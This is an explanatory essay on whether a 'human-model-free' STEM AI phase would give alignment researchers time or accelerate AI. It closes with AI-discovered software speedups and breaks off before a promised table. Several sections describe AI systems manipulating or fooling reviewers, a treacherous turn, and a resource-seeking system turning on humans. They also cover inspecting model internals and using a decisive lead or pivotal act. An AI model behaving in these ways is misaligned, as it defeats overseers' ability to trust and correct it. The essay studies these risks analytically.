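# Whether a human-model-free AI phase buys time or speeds up capabilities

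## What is a human-model-free phase, and what is disputed about it?

A human-model-free phase is a proposed period of AI development in which developers would confine the most powerful AI systems to science, engineering and mathematics, and keep human models out of them. A human model is an AI system's internal representation of how people think, what they want or what they will approve. Systems that need human models to advise, persuade or look after people would come later.

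The idea comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment differs from capability, which is what a system can do, and a system can become much more capable without becoming any better aligned. The phase appeals mainly to people who fear that capability is advancing faster than alignment. They are concerned with general AI, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, including work that requires understanding people. The dispute is over how some years of purely technical AI would affect when general AI arrives. Those years might give alignment researchers more time, but they might also give the builders of general AI better algorithms, better chips and more electricity.

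### The case against human models

The argument for keeping human models out comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in February 2019 by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of alignment. Kumar and Garrabrant note that people find it hard to specify what they want, especially in complicated matters. Much alignment research therefore has the machine learn what people want from what they say, do and approve, which gives the machine a human model. One of the paper's examples is a program that reads a description of an outcome and predicts, very accurately, whether a person would say yes or no to it.

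Such a program captures approval, which can differ from what people would want on reflection. To show why this matters, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system designing the public transport of a new city. Its developers are fairly confident in it but not certain. They run it on data from an invented city, then on data from a much odder one, and it produces sensible-looking designs supported by arguments and metrics. The developers then have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

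Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a lot depends on whether the system contains a human model. Without one, the system cannot directly aim for the reviewers' approval, so a design that looks good to them is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does contain a human model, the design may look good because the system has worked out what reviewers like. The reviewers should then expect to be fooled wherever a plausible bad design is easier to produce than a good one.

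Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a system's designs are good and that reviewers pass 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, perhaps 10% of its bad designs pass by luck. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. If the system instead tailors its work to the reviewers so that 80% of its bad designs pass, that probability falls to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32), or about 63%. The designs are no worse on average, but passing review now raises the probability that a design is good only from 60% to about 63%.

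Kumar and Garrabrant's first of two main reasons for caution is that human models make audits less independent. They compare this to a student preparing from past exam papers, which makes marks an increasingly poor measure of how well the student knows the subject. Leaving human models out does not completely solve the problem. If developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, repeating this process favours designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant regard that pressure as weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not within each one.

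Their other main reason is that a system that accurately represents how its overseers reason, and what they tend to overlook, already has most of what it would need to manipulate or deceive them. A modest bug or a badly specified goal could then do far more harm than the same mistake in a system that models only bridges. They add, with less emphasis, that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and might act as a separate agent inside the larger system.

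Human modelling comes in degrees, so a "human-model-free" system is really one that does very little of it. A transport system is for people, so the task of designing one carries information about them, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. It is also unclear how to put such a system to good use. If it solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, somebody would still have to use the solution to bring about a better future, and the system would not help them decide what "better" means.

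MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) fairly described Kumar and Garrabrant's post as a call for the safety community to begin prioritising approaches that work without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant want more engineering research of this kind, partly so that safety methods exist if someone builds a highly capable system that lacks human models. They say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. They do not claim that avoiding human models would delay general AI, so the post is not a plan for buying time, although it can be misread as one.

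### STEM AI

The next year, Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, described a more definite design in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He was comparing proposals rather than advocating this one. For each, he asked whether its training objective was safe to aim at, whether training would actually produce a system with that objective, and whether the method could compete on cost and usefulness.

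Developers would train a STEM AI purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also inspect the inside of the trained model with transparency tools to make sure it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. "Sandbox" here means a permitted range of subjects more than a sealed computer. The choice of training problems keeps out most information about people, and the inspection is meant to catch any that gets in anyway or that the model works out for itself.

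The inspection matters because technical work does not make a system harmless. Hubinger thinks that, in the limit, the best STEM AIs would likely have goals that bring them into conflict with humans. The usual reasoning is that more resources help with almost any objective, including proving theorems, and humans also use resources. He hopes that a model that never considers anything beyond its technical problems will not develop such goals.

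Even a perfect inspection of a model would not be enough, because a model that thinks only about its sandbox can still create other models that think about things outside it. For example, a STEM AI asked to find the best search procedure for new catalysts might write a learning program that, once running, might learn about the laboratory and the people in it. Inspectors who looked only at the original model would find nothing but chemistry.

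Hubinger sees two ways to close the gap. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any optimisation process of its own, or permit only short-sighted optimisation, which judges each output against a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences. He says it is somewhat unclear which is right. He argues that either condition should be easier to enforce without human models, since a model that represents agents such as humans is more likely to become an agent itself.

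He thinks confining a STEM AI to technical problems could severely limit its usefulness. But he also thinks a system that solved problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and might cure major illnesses.

### From a design to a phase

In a human-model-free phase, developers first build powerful technical systems and check them for human models. Governments, companies and laboratories use the systems' results while alignment researchers work on the harder case of systems that understand people. Developers build those systems at full strength only after the alignment work has advanced far enough.

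Hubinger describes part of this sequence. He suggests that the gains from STEM AI could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no rival could overcome, and that they could then invest heavily in aligning other forms of AI. His claim is about money and power, and it implies nothing definite about timing. Garrabrant said in a 2021 conversation with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that he did not want the restriction to last forever. The claim that the phase would postpone general AI goes beyond both statements and needs its own evidence.

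Proponents hope that technical systems would deliver much of what people want from advanced AI, such as medicines and cheap energy, with less risk of deception. This would ease the pressure to build general AI and give researchers more time and money to solve alignment.

The worry is that the same systems would improve the algorithms, chips and power supply that general AI also depends on. General AI could then arrive sooner, or in a larger jump, with no more progress on alignment.

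In his own discussion of STEM AI, Hubinger warns that the technology it produces could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. He also objects that a system that must not model people cannot help with alignment research.

People who argue about the phase tend to conflate when general AI arrives, how suddenly it arrives, and how much alignment work is done by then. These can change in different directions. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the combinations.

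| Scenario | General AI arrives after | The final jump takes | Needed alignment work complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phase | 10 years | 3 years | 50% |
| Phase, as supporters hope | 15 years | 3 years | 90% |
| Phase, as critics fear | 8 years | 3 months | 40% |
| Late but sudden | 15 years | 3 months | 60% |
| Early but well prepared | 8 years | 3 years | 70% |

In the "late but sudden" case, the restriction holds general AI back for five years. Better chips and algorithms accumulate in the meantime, and developers put them all to use at once when the restriction ends. This store of unused potential is usually called a capability overhang. It is not obvious that five extra years are worth a jump that leaves three months to notice and correct mistakes. In the "early but well prepared" case, the phase does not delay general AI, but the wealth it creates pays for so much additional alignment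 research that the world is better prepared at year eight than it would have been at year ten. Showing that the phase delays general AI or speeds it up is therefore not enough to show whether the phase helps or harms.

### Specialist systems and language models

The best-known example of powerful AI without human models is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It aligns similar protein sequences from different organisms and predicts a structure from their similarities and differences. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the 2021 version reached almost 90% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. Protein sequences contain no information about what a biologist would like to hear. AlphaFold is also very narrow and cannot even propose an experiment.

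Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which, by contrast, learn from human writing. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, they are trained on trillions of words, spanning much of recorded human knowledge. Representing what a person believes and wants helps a system predict what that person will write next, so this training produces human models with little extra effort. Developers then typically train the systems further on human judgements of their answers, which is nearly the same as the approval-predicting setup that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about.

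In November 2022, Eleni Angelou suspected that doing science had some special property that would push an AI system towards having goals of its own. In 2023 she studied AI "science models" with Tilli and colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and she later decided that science was probably not special in this way. She also became less hopeful that AI scientists could be very useful without being dangerous after looking closely at what STEM AI required. Developers would have had to train the model on formal material and keep it within its subject, but language models had already been trained on text from the internet. She concluded that a safe, confined scientific assistant was no longer possible without a dramatic change in how people build AI.

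Events up to late 2026 mostly support her view. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work, including projects around its Gemini language model, with some going to other specialist fields such as fusion and genomics. The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of research. According to Exame's *Corrida entre DeepMind, Anthropic e Meta vai além dos chatbots* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Science is a working environment built around a language model, with research tools and more than 60 scientific databases, rather than a new scientific model.

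The break-up of the AlphaFold team is weaker evidence than it looks. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, says it happened because the system had largely done its job and outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. Specialist systems are also still advancing. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, reported that a newer tool, ESMFold2, has produced an open protein atlas with far wider coverage than AlphaFold's. Angelou's "no longer possible" is therefore too strong for narrow tools, but it holds up much better for what a phase would need, a system with broad scientific ability and no human models.

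Narrow AI tools are now being used as parts of more general systems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves) using specialist models for proteins, materials and weather. When a language model controls AlphaFold, the combined system contains human models even though AlphaFold itself does not. A human-model-free phase would require frontier developers to separate the two. Developers currently gain most from combining them, so somebody would have to pay for the separation or enforce it.

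Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, is already moving away from human text. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* (The Decoder) reports that Silver thinks human knowledge limits language models and wants a system that discovers the foundations of "all knowledge" for itself. This could produce the change of method that Angelou thought necessary without producing a STEM AI. All knowledge includes knowledge of people, and a system that learns from experience of the world will learn about them unless its developers take care to prevent it.

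## How could restricted technical AI give alignment researchers more time?

A human-model-free phase could help alignment researchers by delaying general AI, or by letting them finish more work before it arrives. The published case for either is thin, and comes mostly from a few paragraphs by Hubinger and a long 2021 argument between Garrabrant and Shah, who was by then at DeepMind. Shah had already criticised *Thoughts on Human Models* in online comments in 2019.

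### Less reason to hurry

If restricted technical AI supplied the medicines, materials and profits that people want from AI, companies might build general AI more slowly, giving alignment researchers extra years. Hubinger thinks the gains from STEM AI could exceed those from any other kind, and writes that it might be a perfectly acceptable substitute for anyone who wants AI for these benefits. The argument depends on how many developers fit that description, which he does not say.

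The case that restricted technical AI could give researchers more time is most convincing for medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), considers how soon people should launch AI far beyond human ability if only the interests of those already alive count. Those people face death from ageing and disease anyway, so he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But if people became confident that medicine could, without such AI, cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years, because that wait would harm existing people less than a ten-year wait would now. (Five years at today's risk of death plus 45 at a tenth of it equal 9.5 years at today's risk.) An AI system limited to biology and chemistry might find such a treatment, and the case for haste would weaken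 as soon as one looked likely.

Companies have other reasons to hurry. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that research and development contributed roughly a fifth of US labour productivity growth from 1988 to 2022 (about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year). About half the growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machinery. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it. Epoch AI therefore expects AI companies to earn more from automating ordinary office work than from systems that help biologists.

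These figures do not refute Hubinger's argument, because they describe research at the pace of human researchers. Epoch AI accepts that a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Growth statistics also leave out much of a cure's value to a cancer patient. The objection about who gets the money is stronger, because a company choosing between a cure and a customer-service program can earn more from the program even if the cure is worth more to the world.

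Profits from technical AI could even increase spending on general models. In an invented example, a company spends $90 billion of its $100 billion AI budget on general models. If profits from its technical products raise the budget to $120 billion, spending on general models falls only if their share drops below 75%. At the original 90% share, it rises to $108 billion.

In 2025 and 2026, companies seem to have added restricted technical AI to their general AI work more than they replaced that work with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview carried by Fanatical Futurist (2025) that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, and DeepMind would have done more things like AlphaFold and maybe cured cancer. That is close to a science-first phase, and it did not happen, though few people have been in a better position to bring one about. DeepMind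 broke up the team that built AlphaFold even though the work earned Hassabis a Nobel Prize.

DeepMind's founding plan had the opposite order. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis says he pitched the company to investors in 2010 with a plan to first solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He described the mission in the same words to Fortune (2026). For someone who sees general intelligence as the best tool for science, wanting cures is a reason to build general AI sooner.

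Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also gives substitution little weight. It forecasts that AI investment will keep growing exponentially until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives that this trend might change are investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of much of R&D. It does not include a loss of demand to scientific systems among them.

All this evidence comes from before scientific AI has delivered cures. When Fortune interviewed Hassabis, it was still uncertain whether the first cancer drugs from Isomorphic, a company that grew out of AlphaFold, would enter clinical trials in 2026. Working drugs might reduce the demand for general AI, even though a database of protein structures has not.

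It is also unclear whether restricted systems could deliver those drugs. In a comment on *The costs of caution*, an online post about slowing AI down, one reader suggested that if the danger comes from language models and the medicine comes from something else, people can slow language models without delaying the medicine. The reader conceded that this was not exactly true, since a language model might automate medical research.

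Epoch AI gives a reason to take that concession seriously. Its researchers reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and guessed that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Those six included just one of the five most important tasks. Much of the remaining work involves handling samples and equipment. An AI system that automated whole research projects would also have to coordinate with human teams, which is hard without a human model. Developers could leave such tasks to human scientists, but the cures would come more slowly.

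Shah made a more general objection in 2019, that avoiding human models reduces performance. He imagined all the ways an AI system might behave and asked how much information it would take to pick out the behaviour people want. Each bit halves the possibilities, so ten bits can pick out one behaviour from about a thousand, and twenty bits can pick out one from about a million. The most useful systems obtain the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with that much information understands people well, so developers who keep human models out end up with a less useful product. Shah compared the Siri of the time with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

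If he is right, substitution works only for goods that developers can specify without describing people, such as a protein's shape but not a good personal assistant. In 2021 Shah agreed that AI could do some superhuman scientific work without human models, citing AlphaFold. But he would have bet against training a system that way to reason well about science in general, because learning reasoning from people seemed so much easier. Garrabrant doubted that human reasoning was much better to imitate than people's ideas about how an ideal reasoner would decide. The industry has since taken the approach Shah thought easier, training language models on human text.

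### Spending a lead on alignment

Hubinger suggests that the owners of STEM AI could use a decisive lead to do the work of alignment. This requires that no rival can pressure the leader into building general AI before that work is done, though rivals may still want to build it themselves.

The time gained depends heavily on the size of the developer's lead. A developer who is three years ahead can pause for three years before a rival catches up. If products and papers from the developer's technical AI let the rival work one and a half times as fast, the pause shrinks to two years. To gain more time than that, the developer needs a large enough lead to stop the rival or persuade it to stop.

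Shah argued in 2019 that research on avoiding human models matters only if developers leave the most useful AI systems unbuilt until somebody has solved the problems with human models. He saw two ways this could happen. The world could coordinate very strongly, or a single developer or a group with shared aims could get far ahead of the others and carry out a "pivotal act", an intervention big enough to settle who controls what happens next. Shah thought a single leader was particularly unlikely. He had no strong view on coordination, though he guessed that other people were pessimistic about it.

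He saw another difficulty for the single leader. Taking control of events requires anticipating how governments and the public will react, and the AI can't help with that because it must not model people. Humans would have to devise the whole plan, and the AI would contribute only some powerful new technology.

Participants took up the same question in the discussion after the 2021 conversation. Ben Pace thought that somebody who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have found several ways to use that advantage. In practice, he hoped for gentler methods, such as providing so much value to others that they let you steer. Shah replied that this seemed hard unless you were already a big power. He would bet against anyone taking over the world with scientific knowledge alone, though he thought 99% confidence was probably a bit too high. Joe Collman pointed out that the winner would still have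 an unsolved alignment problem.

Collman's point is less damaging here than it sounds, because a lead only has to provide the time and money to solve that problem. But it matters who holds the lead, because owning a very profitable STEM AI doesn't make a company want to spend the profits on alignment, and a company that has just won a technological race may well believe it can handle the next system too.

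### A ban that inspectors could check

By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was one he said the 2019 post had left out. It concerns what inspectors can tell apart inside a system.

A rule that bans only manipulation still lets the system think about people. Inspectors then have to distinguish a system that models its overseers in order to help them from one that models them in order to fool them, and the internal workings of the two may look almost identical. If the rule bans all thinking about people, inspectors have to distinguish thinking about people from thinking about physics, which is much easier. Garrabrant guessed that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell a system thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of telling honest modelling of humans from manipulative modelling.

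Suppose inspectors examine 100,000 reasoning steps from a system that advises patients. Nearly all the steps involve people, and ten are manipulative. If the inspectors' detector wrongly flags 1% of the other steps, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. A system that designs turbines doesn't need to model people, so its inspectors can treat any sign of a human model as a violation without judging what the model is for.

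A safer interval of this kind can help alignment researchers without delaying general AI. It makes a catastrophe less likely in the years before general AI arrives, so researchers are more likely to get the time they expected to have. If the most powerful systems carried a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 82%. At 0.5% a year, it would be about 95%.

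All of this assumes a working check, and in 2021 Garrabrant could describe only the beginnings of one. He started with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Inspectors would look for information about humans in the system's internal states. He mentioned a crude precedent in lending software, where developers test whether they can work out applicants' race from a late stage of the program's calculations, then train the program to remove that information. He thought inspectors would need something much better, perhaps based on a concept nobody had yet invented. If the check takes 20 years to develop, the safer interval cannot properly begin until then, and general AI may already have arrived.

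The ban also interferes with other kinds of oversight. Developers can judge an AI system by its results alone, or they can also give it feedback on how it reached them. This feedback contains a lot of information about how people think, which Shah came to appreciate during the conversation. He said it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he made up that number. For a system that works in sales or marketing, it might add only 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people.

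Developers who supervise a technical system's reasoning let in information about people. They can avoid this by judging only its answers, but then they depend on something like evolution to find a way of reasoning that works, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger, but he thought it different in kind from the danger of manipulation and would not say with confidence which was worse.

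Shah also replied that whether STEM AI is safer depends on how capable it is. He mostly accepted that it would be safer when somewhat smarter than humans, because a system that knows little about people will struggle to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. But for systems arbitrarily far above human level, he found STEM AI much more frightening than the alternative. A very capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would then discover humans, learn about them very quickly, and turn on them. An AI that had learned from human oversight might at least have absorbed the idea of doing what its overseers wanted.

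Garrabrant did not really dispute this. He said that human values have to get into the future at some point, and that in a sense the plan postpones the problem. Shah was content to postpone it. The safer interval therefore starts around human-level ability and ends at some higher level that neither claimed to know. How many years it lasts depends on how fast systems pass through that range, so a technical AI that is good at improving AI would shorten it.

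It is also unclear exactly what the ban should cover. Someone in the discussion asked about decision theory, the general study of how agents should choose, which involves no facts specific to humans. Garrabrant found a system that thinks about agents in general "already scary", though less so than one that models people. Shah thought the ban should probably cover decision theory. A stricter ban is safer, but he and Garrabrant both recognized that it might rule out some powerful scientific work if that work requires thinking about agents.

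### Better tools for alignment

Technical AI might also build something that alignment researchers could use. Garrabrant's example was HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a scheme in which a person answers a question with help from other people. Each of them can consult more people in the same way, so an enormous tree of humans works on the problem.

Nobody can run HCH today, but researchers can approximate it with iterated amplification. A person answers questions with help from an AI model, developers train the model to imitate the person-plus-model team, and they repeat the cycle. Hubinger notes that this leads to HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training. Any model trained in practice would only approximate HCH, and it may have picked up aims that no person in the HCH tree would share.

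Garrabrant thought a real HCH would be much safer than an imitation of one, and that only computing power and technology stood in the way. A technical AI could in principle supply both. To be concrete, he gave a plan he called silly: turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan human brains, and run a literal HCH on it. Donald Hobson, another participant in the discussion, asked why anyone would bother with the HCH tree. He said computers like that could run copies of alignment researchers for a virtual century in five minutes (about ten million times normal speed). Garrabrant thought this was much the same idea.

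If it worked, it would give alignment researchers more time than anything else in this section, because they could do centuries of work even if general AI were five years away. Hubinger similarly suggested that developers might reduce the dangers of his own proposal by concentrating STEM AI on technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain as software). He also said it was quite unclear whether this was possible or would help.

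How to build such tools is mostly unknown. Garrabrant could imagine training a system on mathematics, or on problems in a physics simulator, without human data, but he did not know how to get from there to reliable brain scanning. When another participant asked for a plausible example, he said he had no good story for physics as it actually is, and could only describe an imaginary world in which cracking one mathematical code would give unlimited computing power. He took this to show that the plan was possible in principle and that its success depended on facts about physics. That is a fair logical point, but it does not identify anything a government or laboratory could build.

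Brain scanning also fits poorly with the requirement that the system know nothing about people. The physics of a scanner need not involve psychology, but checking that a scan had captured a working mind would require comparing it with how the person thinks and behaves. Humans would have to make that comparison themselves or give the system the information they were trying to keep from it.

HCH might not be safe even with unlimited computing power. Collman worried that a person deep in the tree who was given a small chemistry question would ignore it and send back whatever they believed would do the world the most good. Garrabrant said he would choose people who follow instructions. Charlie Steiner, another participant, thought HCH was quite unlikely to preserve human values at all. Hobson expected a small tree to work, but expected a very large one to fill up with ideas that spread because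 they are catchy. A computer powerful enough to run HCH could also run a badly aligned general AI, so its builders would have to prevent anyone else from using it.

### What Garrabrant and Shah agreed on

Garrabrant argued that developers may be able to train a powerful AI for scientific work without human models, that such an AI may be enough to save the world, and that it may be substantially safer than the alternatives. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. He said they would both call the approach unlikely to work, and Garrabrant did not object.

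They differed more about the alternatives. Shah thought that human oversight of systems that do model people had a pretty good chance, and that it was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as an approach without human models. If the chance for oversight were 50%, the chance for the other approach would be less than 0.5%. He was speaking off the cuff, so the ratio is better read as a strong opinion than as an estimate. Garrabrant thought no existing plan was likely to work, so he wanted researchers to keep several kinds of plan open, especially neglected ones. Someone who shares his pessimism can reasonably support research on an approach that is unlikely to work and that Shah would not fund.

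They also agreed that some tasks require far more human modelling than others, and that a system is harder to oversee when its ordinary work is close to manipulation. In his written summary of the conversation, Shah said it was worth pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He considered this roughly independent of technical research, at least at the time.

That is a much milder policy than a human-model-free phase. A research funder could adopt it now by paying for fusion models instead of advertising models, without needing a way to detect human models or an agreement among rivals. But it would give alignment researchers much less time, since the companies building general AI could continue as before.

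## How far can such systems speed up AI software?

A funder who pays for physics and engineering systems will end up with some that are good at solving problems in computing, and the companies building general AI would be glad to use them. These systems could help soonest with software, because a developer can use a better algorithm in its next training run, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured.

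### What a 1% saving is worth

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance an AI system gets from each arithmetic operation. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), that efficiency grows by a factor of about three a year. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

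According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the AI system of that name cut the training time of Google's Gemini language model by 1%. This saving comes from running operations faster, not from needing fewer of them, but it still raises effective compute. Training in 99% of the time is like having 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, times the computing power. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by that factor in ln(1.0101)/ln(3) ≈ 0.0091 years, or a little over three days. A company would need about 109 such savings, compounding, to match a full year of progress.

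The threefold figure is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models with earlier ones they matched using less training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year. The median is about 10, but the paper treats the method as quite unreliable because it had so little data. Gemini's 1% equals about a day and a half of progress if efficiency grows tenfold a year, or about five days if it only doubles.

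*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates somewhat slower progress, with a total gain of about 3,360 times over a period for which Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 2.25 times a year instead of 2.7. Most of the gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That change accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave a further factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

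The gain also depends on the size of the training run. With 10^16 operations, a tiny run by current standards, the decade's progress may be only a factor of 20. Ordinary improvement in chips would give a factor of about 32 over the same time.

Most of the efficiency trend therefore reflects a few ideas about how to design and size a model. Technical AI could speed up the trend a lot if it produced more ideas like those. So far, its reported successes have mostly been faster versions of existing routines.

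### Systems that learned without human text

DeepMind built two systems that searched for faster algorithms without learning from human writing. The first, AlphaTensor, looked for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simple array corresponding to one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce the board to zeros in as few moves as possible. Any game that ends in zeros gives a provably correct algorithm.

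AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate how many more are needed to finish the game, while a tree search explores promising sequences of moves. The network learned from its own games and from five million artificial examples. These were easy to make because the researchers could choose random moves first, then add them up to get a board. Training took about a week.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. The previous best was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. AI training does not use arithmetic modulo 2, and fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, so these results alone are weak evidence that systems like AlphaTensor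 can speed up AI software.

In a second experiment, the team added a reward for short running times, measured on Nvidia's V100 chip and Google's TPU v2, and had AlphaTensor optimise the multiplication of matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. Their announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), reports that the resulting algorithms ran 10–20% faster than those commonly used on the same chips. Algorithms tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

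Suppose, generously, that matrix multiplication takes up 80% of a training run and that all of it becomes 15% faster. The whole run would then go about 1.12 times as fast, a gain equal to 37 days of progress at the threefold rate. The team timed single multiplications, not training runs. They also had not optimised the algorithms to keep rounding errors small (numerical stability), and training neural networks involves a great deal of rounding.

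Simpler methods soon overtook part of this work. Kauers and Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices with a flip graph, a map of correct algorithms that a program explores by making small changes to get from one to the next. The method needs no neural network. Other researchers have since used flip graphs to improve the 5×5 record at least twice more, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026).

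DeepMind's second system, AlphaDev, writes short programs in assembly code, the basic instructions a processor carries out. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) again set up the task as a game in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. AlphaDev adds one instruction at a time, the computer runs the unfinished program on test inputs, and the reward depends on whether the output is right and how fast the program is. The learning method is related to AlphaTensor's, and the training material included no human code.

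AlphaDev's programs sort three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, AlphaDev only matched the human version. When the team translated the programs into C++ for a standard software library, sorting became up to 70% faster for sequences of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. The team measured these speedups on ARMv8, Intel Skylake and AMD Zen 2 processors.

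AlphaDev also improved hashing, which turns a piece of data into a short code so that a program can find it quickly. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports a 30% gain for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) built AlphaDev's sorting routines into quicksort, a common method for long lists. On already sorted lists of 10,000 items, their version ran about 1.5 times as fast as the classical one. These gains are useful for databases and web services, but training a neural network involves little sorting or hashing, so AlphaDev has probably done almost nothing to bring general AI closer.

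Others soon improved on AlphaDev's sorting results too. Mankowitz and colleagues claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Within two months, Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gave two counterexamples and a faster version in C and C++. Ullrich and Hack's *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024) then used A*, a standard search method, with shortcuts designed for sorting. Running on an ordinary notebook computer, their program found sorting routines about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev did, including better routines for three and four numbers.

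Both results were responses to AlphaDev, so it deserves some credit for them. But if someone can do the same job with a notebook, the gain hardly depends on powerful AI and would be available with or without a human-model-free phase.

### AlphaEvolve and the help it gets from human text

AlphaEvolve has had more direct effects on AI development. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it imitates natural selection. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model alters some of the better ones. An evaluator, which a person usually supplies, scores the results, and the process repeats. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, a human programmer also writes instructions for the task and a first version of the program.

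AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones for Gemini. This sped up one kernel (a heavily used low-level routine) by 23%, which led to the 1% saving in training time. If nothing else changed, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

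AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, a routine inside transformers, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. That time saving could matter more than the 1% if kernel work is holding researchers up.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had become a regular part of Google's infrastructure by May 2026. In two days it found better rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and led to compiler methods that shrank stored software by nearly 9%.

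Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to train and run models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, repeats the earlier figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%.

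The table converts some of these gains into days of ordinary progress in algorithmic efficiency. It treats the recovered computing power as 0.7% more compute.

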